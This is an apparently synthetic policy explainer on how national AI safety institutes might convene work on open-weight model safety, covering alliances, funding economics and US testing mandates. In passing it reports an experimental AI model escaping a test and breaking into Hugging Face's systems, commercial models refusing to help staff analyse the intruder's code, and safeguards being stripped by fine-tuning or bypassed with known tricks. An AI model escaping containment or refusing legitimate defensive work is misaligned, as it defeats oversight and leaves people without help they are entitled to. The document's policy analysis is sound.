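# How national AI safety institutes can convene collaboration on open-weight model safety

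## What are national AI safety institutes, and what makes open-weight models a separate safety problem?

A national AI safety institute, or institute for short, is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and supports research on their risks. Most have no power to regulate. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into a model through training and place others around it, such as a filter on the questions users send. Many of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers and being able to change it. Developers lose that control when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. As of late 2026, open-weight models come close to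 the best closed models on public tests.

### The institutes

National AI safety institutes began in the UK. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to work on the most advanced models, and that November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together because all were technical government bodies that worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They focused on evaluations, but also did research, helped to develop standards, and connected governments,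 industry and society.

Later bodies vary more. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, in 2024. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November of that year. France created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. India announced its institute at about the same time, and Australia followed in November 2025. Araujo and colleagues had already seen signs, especially in France and India, that some governments would want their institutes to promote innovation and public benefit as well as safety. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models and works with the institutes as a partner, but it is a different kind of body because it regulates the whole EU market in AI.

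The two best-known institutes have both changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both its old and new names are usually shortened to UK AISI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the American one's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and turned its focus to US competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The new term covers the same technologies for now, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. The American institute now has a third name, which is the title of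 its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Canada's institute is also abbreviated to CAISI, but it is a separate body.

### Weights, and who publishes them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They store what the model has learned. Training is expensive, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it again. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer Willison's running notes on new models (2026).

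Users of a closed model reach it only through its developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. People usually modify it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour, including its safeguards. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it.

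People often say "open-source" when they mean "open-weight", and the difference is large in practice. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, and finds that none provides the information about training data that the definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together, which shows that fuller release is possible. Licences also differ. Willison notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models and has more than 20 million dollars in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

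Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The table lists one recent model from each developer ranked in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* (a comparison of open-weight models) on 17 November 2026. The score combines nine tests, including ones for coding, scientific reasoning and office work.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 |
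| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 31 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 |
| InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 20 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | 18 |
| Reflection | United States | Beam 1.0 | 18 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 |

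Several other companies also release open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five models that led weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. Tencent and MiniMax were among their developers. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they overstate the Chinese share of overall use. Baidu, which was once committed to closed models, has also begun to publish weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In the United States, OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Amazon (2026) joined them on 1 December with a model called Ergo.

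The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model. When Amazon tested both on private tasks from its own businesses, which no developer could have trained on, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon's own model also trailed Opus by about twenty points, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the gap. Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are, which is one reason UK AISI's separate measurements of the gap are useful.

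### What publication changes

A company with a closed model can withdraw it, monitor it for misuse, cut off a customer's access, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies people run on their own machines. Even if it releases a corrected version, it cannot make them install it. Anyone with a copy can also alter or remove the model's safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes as quick and cheap to do.

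Licence terms do little to fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. It also notes that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a comparable one after hardly any testing. The first company's caution then does little to reduce the risk.

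In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that this was little evidence about more capable models to come. More capable models have since been released. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, published a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks in exploiting software flaws. According to the results quoted by Willison, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The previous version, GLM-5.2, never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and the benchmark is internal, so the finding needs an independent repeat, but a jump from zero to near parity within one model generation is hard to explain by bias alone.

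Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already obtain, often called its marginal risk. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. On that view, one more release changes little. But every developer can say the same of its own release, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

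Open weights also have real benefits, most clearly for research. A scientist who has the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and study dangerous behaviour without asking the developer's permission. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed developers give special access to researchers who work on cyber defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. An incident in the summer of 2026 supports her point. After an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models. Those models refused because of their safety restrictions, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

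The same access lets more people look for faults, and they may not share the developer's interest in what they find. Most businesses care more about cost. Mozilla put the best open model of September 2026 three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60 per cent of the price, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails. Some buyers choose open weights for privacy, because a bank or hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending its records to a supplier.

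Published weights also make customers less dependent on a handful of companies, and UK AI Security Institute researchers list lower market concentration among the benefits. The effect is limited because only an organisation with a great deal of money can train a leading model. No one has measured the economic gain well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to infer from related evidence, such as GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before.

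### From developer to user

A company has more control over a model's safety before it publishes the weights than anyone will have afterward. It can remove material on weapons from the training data so that the model learns little about them. It can give outside testers access to the weights so they can estimate the worst the model could do in hostile hands. It can document the results for those who will build on the model, or withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute consider data curation and full-access audits two of the most important measures for open-weight models, though they present their ratings as best guesses.

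The company can also release Alder in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 that same month but withheld the weights until it had completed what it called "safety hardening", Willison notes. Until the weights are released, the developer can still correct a fault in one place for every user.

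Alder then goes up on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The host can require people to identify themselves before they download it, and can take down versions adapted for harmful purposes. It can also help trace which later models descend from Alder, using marks hidden in the weights, although a determined person can get around these marks. If Alder itself turns out to be dangerous, removing it from the site slows its spread but does not delete existing copies.

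A small firm that downloads Alder and fine-tunes it to write up doctors' notes may cause harm unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. The developer's test results are therefore not enough to show that the firm's version is safe. The firm has to choose its training data carefully, test its own version again, and tell its customers what it has changed.

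One customer, a hospital supplier, puts the adapted model into a product. The supplier can apply many of the safeguards used with closed models, such as filtering questions and answers, watching for misuse, checking who its clients are, and replacing the model when a better version appears. If the supplier connects Alder to software that lets the model act by itself, such as by opening files or running code, the permissions the supplier grants matter as much as the model. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the isolated computing environments in which it runs.

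The user comes last and has the fewest tools. A doctor can check a note before signing it, limit the system's access to the records it needs, and report errors to the supplier. But users can also bypass the supplier and download Alder themselves, and then the only safeguards are those the developer trained into it. Fewer people can run larger models themselves. Willison judges that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B suits a well-equipped laptop. Kimi K3 is far too large for one, so most people who want to use it must go through a company with the hardware to run it. OpenRouter already listed seven such providers on the day Moonshot released the weights, and each could decide what to filter and monitor.

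## Why does open-weight safety need a convener, and must it be a government body?

No single party controls the safety of an open-weight model at every stage from developer to user. A reliable test for fine-tuned models would help everyone involved, but nobody has a strong reason to pay for it alone. A convener brings independent parties together, sets a shared agenda and keeps the joint work going. National institutes could do this, but so could companies and non-profit foundations, which have organised on a large scale since July 2026. The case for a public convener therefore depends on what these private groups cannot do.

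### The coordination argument

Suppose five developers publish open-weight models and could all use the same tool, such as a test of whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. The tool costs 4 units of money to build and is worth 2 units to each developer (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Together the five would gain 10 units from spending 4, so the tool is worth building. But a developer that builds it alone pays 4 and gets back 2, while each of the others gains 2 for nothing.

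If all five developers split the cost, each pays 0.8 and nets 1.2. Any one of them does better by staying out, because the other four then pay 1 each and the outsider still gets the full benefit of 2. If a second developer drops out, the remaining three pay about 1.33 each and net about 0.67. If a third leaves, the last two would each pay 2 for a benefit of 2, so they have no reason to build the tool. Three developers are therefore enough to build it at a profit, and each of the three knows that leaving could end the project. But every developer would rather be one of the two outside, so all five may wait for somebody else to start.

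A convener can stop developers from waiting for one another by getting them to commit at the same time, on condition that enough others do. It could also restrict the tool to paying members. That works for a trade association's market data, but it works badly for safety because the developers who refuse to pay may have the models that most need testing.

Whether the convener has to be a government depends on what the tool costs and who benefits from it. If the tool is worth 5 units to one of the companies, that company will build it alone and everyone else can use it. NVIDIA may be close to this position because it sells the chips that AI models run on and, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. But suppose the tool costs 12 units, is still worth 2 to each developer, and also spares the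 public harm worth 10. It would be worth 20 to society as a whole but only 10 to the developers, who would lose money even if they cooperated perfectly. Public money or a legal duty would then be needed to account for the public's share of the benefit.

Open-weight developers probably have less reason than closed ones to pay for shared safety tools. A company that sells access to a closed model can win customers with a safer service, but one that gives its model away earns little from what others later do with it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors doubt the economics of a free product. Such a company is unlikely to be the first to pay for a tool its competitors can use.

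A developer may be better off if nobody builds a safety test that its model would fail. Whoever designs the test decides what counts as failing, so companies may distrust one written by a competitor, even if it costs them nothing. A body that doesn't sell models is easier to trust, whether or not it is part of a government.

### The roles of a convener

Some conveners only set an agenda or host meetings. Others test models, fund work, pass on sensitive information or help write standards. Setting an agenda costs the least, and two meetings in late 2024 show how much it can achieve without a budget.

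On 19 November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco, just before the national institutes met there to launch their International Network. More than 45 people from universities, companies, civil society and government drew up a research agenda, a map of the safety tools that open models have and still lack, and a survey of filters for harmful content. The gaps they found included a shortage of tests in languages other than English and weak defences against hidden instructions that hijack a model when it acts on its own.

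The second meeting, a December workshop of international experts, dealt more with institutions. In a statement published by the Center for Data Innovation, the participants called on governments to designate the safety of open-source AI as a critical area for international work. They recommended consistent incident reporting across countries, research on the marginal risk of open release, and test methods that even countries with strained relations could trust. They also wanted the main safety forums to admit countries without an institute. They left open whether standards bodies or the institutes should define standards for open-source AI, and asked for "an enduring, inclusive, community-driven process" that no single country would own.

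That last request is awkward for a national institute that hopes to lead. But the statement carries limited weight. The workshop participants' names were kept secret and, according to the published text, some of them may disagree with parts of it, so outsiders can't tell whether any government or large developer supported it. The statement also assigns hardly any of the work to a particular body. An agenda like this is useful to a convener with staff and money, but it can't replace one.

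Hosting doesn't require a government either. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages many widely used free software projects, offers competing companies a neutral place to work on shared infrastructure, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Funding doesn't always depend on the state. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced 12.5 million dollars from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for the security of open-source software. In June it set up the Appia Foundation, which it describes as a way to turn broad international AI standards into criteria that an auditor can check (Linux Foundation, 2026). Private bodies can write such criteria, which a government can then make binding.

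For testing, the case for a government body is mixed. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes tests the US institute published in November 2024, in which publicly known tricks got past the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a university or a company can run the same kind of test without asking permission. Before release, any tester needs the developer's consent or a legal right to see the model. Institutes mostly rely on consent, which a private tester can also obtain.

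A government is hard to replace as convener when the work depends on secret information. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon may require knowledge that intelligence agencies hold, and only a government can decide who sees it. Companies can hire people with security clearances but cannot grant the clearances. Much ordinary security information is not secret. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them.

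Even that kind of sharing can conflict with competition law, which limits what rivals may agree between themselves. The leading US developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any company using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Only the state can offer that bargain, though the offer would have to come from Congress rather than an institute.

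Formal links with other states also require a government body. A foundation can invite officials from several countries to a meeting, but it cannot commit those countries to recognise one another's tests or exchange confidential results. The United States government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with other governments.

Brookings makes a much broader claim, that only a government agency has the convening power and authority to bring together every relevant party. The US institute's record gave this claim some support when Brookings published it in March 2025. More than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. But several private groups have since attracted many members too.

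### The private alliances

NVIDIA launched the largest of them, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reported 27 founding members, including Microsoft, Dell and SpaceX. By the first days of August, it had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. This speed suggests that companies did not need a government to bring them together, at least for signing up.

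The Alliance works mainly on cyber defence, and as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. Members contribute in kind. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* lists NVIDIA's framework for making the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) easier to trace, Microsoft's system for sending several agents to look for exploitable bugs, and HPE's work on verifying agents' identity. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a file format for model weights that cannot run malicious code when a user opens it. These contributions help companies use open models safely, but they do much less to stop a person who wants to use one for harm. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, saying that the owner of a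 machine that nobody supervises can remove a safety control like any other software.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join at the launch and are still missing from NVIDIA's later list of members. The leading Chinese developers are also missing, and their absence matters more for open-weight safety than Anthropic's. The list includes no government body, though NVIDIA invites governments to take part.

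Some outsiders doubted the founders' motives. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, wanted the largest developers to take part and agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task. A voluntary alliance can draft such rules but cannot impose them on companies that don't join.

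On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation. No single vendor controls the foundation's governance, which partly answers the objection that a chip company was in charge. The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members. The Linux Foundation is neutral between companies, but it favours open weights, so a critic of open release would probably not accept it as a referee. It had signed the industry's July letter supporting them, and it published its own case for them, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), on the day the Alliance began.

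The Alliance's most ambitious plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which its members put out for comment on 4 August. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. As Campus Technology describes the draft, SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, notify the parties affected, and turn recurring failures into tests and security settings that others can reuse. Reviewers would examine the cloud service, the monitoring and the people in charge as well as the model. If an agent had reached real systems by accident, for example, they might recommend blocking all network connections except those on an approved list.

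SAFE, which is still a proposal, would act as a broker without a government in charge, although the draft names government and standards organisations among possible members. Companies would have to trust it with embarrassing evidence, and those with the most to hide could decline. Only a government can legally require them to report.

NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, the Alliance's clearest product so far, on 1 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that NVIDIA developed the free set of tools with Microsoft and other Alliance partners, and that it combines shared definitions of risk, tests for those risks and further training to reduce them. A developer can find a weakness, train the model against it and measure whether the training worked. Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI, Reflection, Inflection AI and Hirundo also contribute. Artificial Analysis has built the risk definitions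 into its Safety Index, which ranks open and closed models. The index uses legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a useless model that refused everything would appear safe.

Model Risk Bench is good evidence against the simplest form of the coordination argument, because companies built a shared tool that anyone may use. NVIDIA's unusual position helps to explain why they did, because a company that profits when the whole market grows can afford to pay for what others use free. But the definitions come from two companies with a large commercial interest in how buyers see open models, and the name of their list, the *Enterprise* Model Risk Management Taxonomy, suggests that they wrote it for business customers. A private sponsor has the least reason to consider harm to people who never bought the product. NVIDIA also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, after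 which one company would own the main site for sharing models, supply the chips that run them and help to define their risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024), so their absence from NVIDIA's group does not mean they refuse all joint work. The coalition, which operates under OASIS, a non-profit that oversees open-source projects, has a different gap because it concentrates on securing AI applications.

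Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund it. Besides the agreement on sharing information, the Forum publishes technical reports and helped create a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. It suits developers that can share what they learn about closed systems. No small company or Chinese company that publishes weights is a member, although such companies may face the same threats with fewer staff.

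ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit closer to the open-source world. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million from funders including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It offers free tools for finding and reviewing harmful content online, and it worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the user writes. A platform can add such a filter to almost any model, but someone running the model at home can leave the filter out.

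MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, published a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. The test gives a model thousands of prompts across twelve categories of hazard and grades the answers. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. MLCommons has worked with the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up, so public and private conveners can work together. AILuminate tests a model as its developer supplies it, so a fine-tuned version needs a new test.

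### What happened with open-source software

Open-source software faced much the same problem before open-weight models did. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a component maintained by a few volunteers and used by companies all over the world. Hardly anyone had paid to check it. On 13 January 2022 the White House brought government officials together with executives from large technology companies and representatives of open-source foundations to discuss what to do.

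The government called the meeting, but others wrote the plan. That May, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, presented ten lines of work, from training programmers to replacing unsafe code, and estimated they would cost about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together initially pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the total.

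The published record covers pledges much better than payments, so it is hard to say how much of the plan the companies financed. Some results are visible, though. Alpha-Omega, a sister project that Microsoft and Google first funded, has paid for security staff at the organisations behind programming languages such as Python and Rust. OpenSSF was still active four years later, and in May 2026 it announced five new members, the first full version of a guide to writing secure Python code and a new project on automated systems that look for flaws, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026).

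In March 2026, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF jointly received $12.5 million. AI had created a new need for the money, because automated tools were finding flaws faster than volunteers could handle the reports. AI companies that otherwise compete hard contributed to a shared fund once a trusted body was there to hold it. The sum is still small compared with the 2022 estimate.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a roadmap for open-source security in September 2023. Early the next year, it worked with an OpenSSF group on principles for package repositories, the sites from which programmers download software components. Several of the largest repositories then committed to security improvements. CISA could not order them to do this, but it had technical staff, a public mission and no competing product. An AI safety institute has roughly the same advantages. Sites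 that host model weights are the nearest equivalent to package repositories, so an institute could try the same approach with them.

The comparison with software security fails because different people suffer from a fault in each case. A company that runs flawed software is usually the first victim of an attack, so it has a reason to install the repair. A person who downloads a model to write malicious code has no reason to install a safer version, and the people at risk may never have heard of the model. Software security therefore resembles the first version of the invented example, in which the tool's users collect its full value, while dangerous misuse of open weights is closer to the version in which most of the benefit goes to the public. A convener that only brings companies together can do a good deal for software security but much less about the misuse of open weights.

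### The letter of July 2026 and the replies

The argument over the government's role became public in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials in Washington were discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that one senior official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used the outputs of US models to train its own, a technique known as distillation. They also report that the Treasury secretary raised the prospect of sanctions.

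On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations answered with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft led the effort, and the first signatories included Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported more than 270 a day later.

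The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that a ban is the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find faults in an open model that nobody would notice in a closed one. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to protect distillation as a normal research method, with narrower legal remedies against those who abuse it.

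They also want public money. The letter calls for more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Three days later, the Alliance made a similar appeal that also included attack simulators. The companies agree with the coordination argument that the market will supply too few common tests. They want the government to help pay for these tests, but they object to it acting as a gatekeeper.

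The main reply came on 27 July, when Anthropic published a statement under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. He added that testing would have to be global to work, so even China would need to take part.

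Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas a defence takes years to develop and distribute even when all goes well. The Hugging Face incident supports the signatories on cyber defence, since the company used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but it provides very little evidence about biology. The balance between attack and defence may well differ from one field to another, so it is better to test each field separately than to argue about openness in general.

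Both sides have a financial stake. NVIDIA gains from more models of every kind, and Anthropic earns its money from closed ones. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, a charge Amodei rejected. Axios found that a company's business model helped predict its position, although OpenAI and Google signed while selling mostly closed models. A tester with no stake in the result is more valuable when the parties with the best data also have the most to gain. An institute can be that tester, and so can a university group with enough computing power and independent funding.

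Others wanted the state to go further. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models in the same month as the letter. In September, after a summer of serious incidents, a coalition of campaign groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The coalition wrote about advanced AI in general and did not discuss how an audit could bind the many people who modify a published model.

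The commentator thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. If he is right, a convener cannot settle the dispute by finding wording that all sides can sign. It can still narrow the dispute by measuring which models are dangerous enough to need a restriction, and companies on both sides say they want such measurements.

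Hedlin proposes public funding instead of a prohibition. The US government would set performance and safety criteria for open-weight models and promise to pay any American developer whose model meets them. It would pay only on delivery and take no share in the company. In the invented example, such a promise would cover the gap between a tool's cost of 12 units and its value of 10 to the developers. Hedlin thinks the real sum would have to be tens of billions of dollars, far more than the alliances have pledged. Someone would also have to judge whether a model met the safety criteria, and an institute that already tests models would be an obvious choice.

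A public body is not automatically independent, though. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected in May to a plan for industry executives to help officials design the government's review of new models. By her figures, private companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates in AI join them. A government tester may therefore depend on the companies for its machines, its recruits and its access to models. Open weights reduce the dependence for access, since an institute can download a published model and test it even if the developer dislikes the results.

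## What is an institute allowed to do, and where does its mandate stop?

An institute's mandate consists of the tasks its government has given it and the powers it has to carry them out. Most institutes have many tasks but few powers: they can test any model that the public can download, but they can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model or keep its weights private. Neither the American nor the British institute has its own statute, so their governments can change what they do very quickly, as the White House did with the American institute several times in 2026.

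### What the American institute is for

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the American institute, then called CAISI, six functions in June 2025. NIST now lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI", under the institute's new name, CAISSI. The institute is industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems. None of the six functions mentions open-weight models, so the institute may work on them but doesn't have to.

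Many of the listed tasks suit a convener. The institute writes guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for risks to national security. An open-weight developer could sign such an agreement and let the institute test a model before publishing the weights. But the tests must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A joint project on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards would fit if it measured how much the model helps with hacking or pathogens, but a project on abusive images would be harder to justify.

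The institute also develops test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. These links give it access to classified information that private conveners lack. The drawback is that a foreign developer would reasonably assume that anything it shared with the institute might reach US intelligence agencies.

Two more functions deal with the systems of "adversaries". The institute compares their capabilities with those of American systems and tracks the adoption of foreign models. It also looks for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can benefit from such tests. But Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so under its mandate the institute treats the most important developers as opponents. Moonshot or Z.ai would have good reason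 to doubt that it could also chair a meeting impartially.

Its last function is to represent American interests abroad. It must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international standards. The experts who met in December 2024 wanted nearly the opposite, a process for open-source safety that no single country would own. With this mandate, the institute can plausibly convene American developers, and perhaps allied ones, but it is badly placed to convene the whole field.

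### Who controlled American testing in 2026

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, national-security officials were taking over much of CAISI's work.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April 2026. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, then deleted the announcement on instructions from the White House. A company that signs a voluntary agreement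 gets little from it except a working relationship and some public credit, so it has less reason to sign if the government can withdraw that credit within weeks.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing scheme for the most capable models. It required them to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials, but it does not mention CAISI.

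The scheme works in stages:

1. The agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

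Developers can refuse to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model, whether open-weight or closed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, who had lobbied against it, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. He also understood that the order would apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability.

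The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways such a scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might stay out, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Open weights add two more problems. The scheme is designed for companies that release a model to a few partners first and to everyone else later, but once the weights are public, there is no list of partners to manage. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a published model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would also fall outside the scheme.

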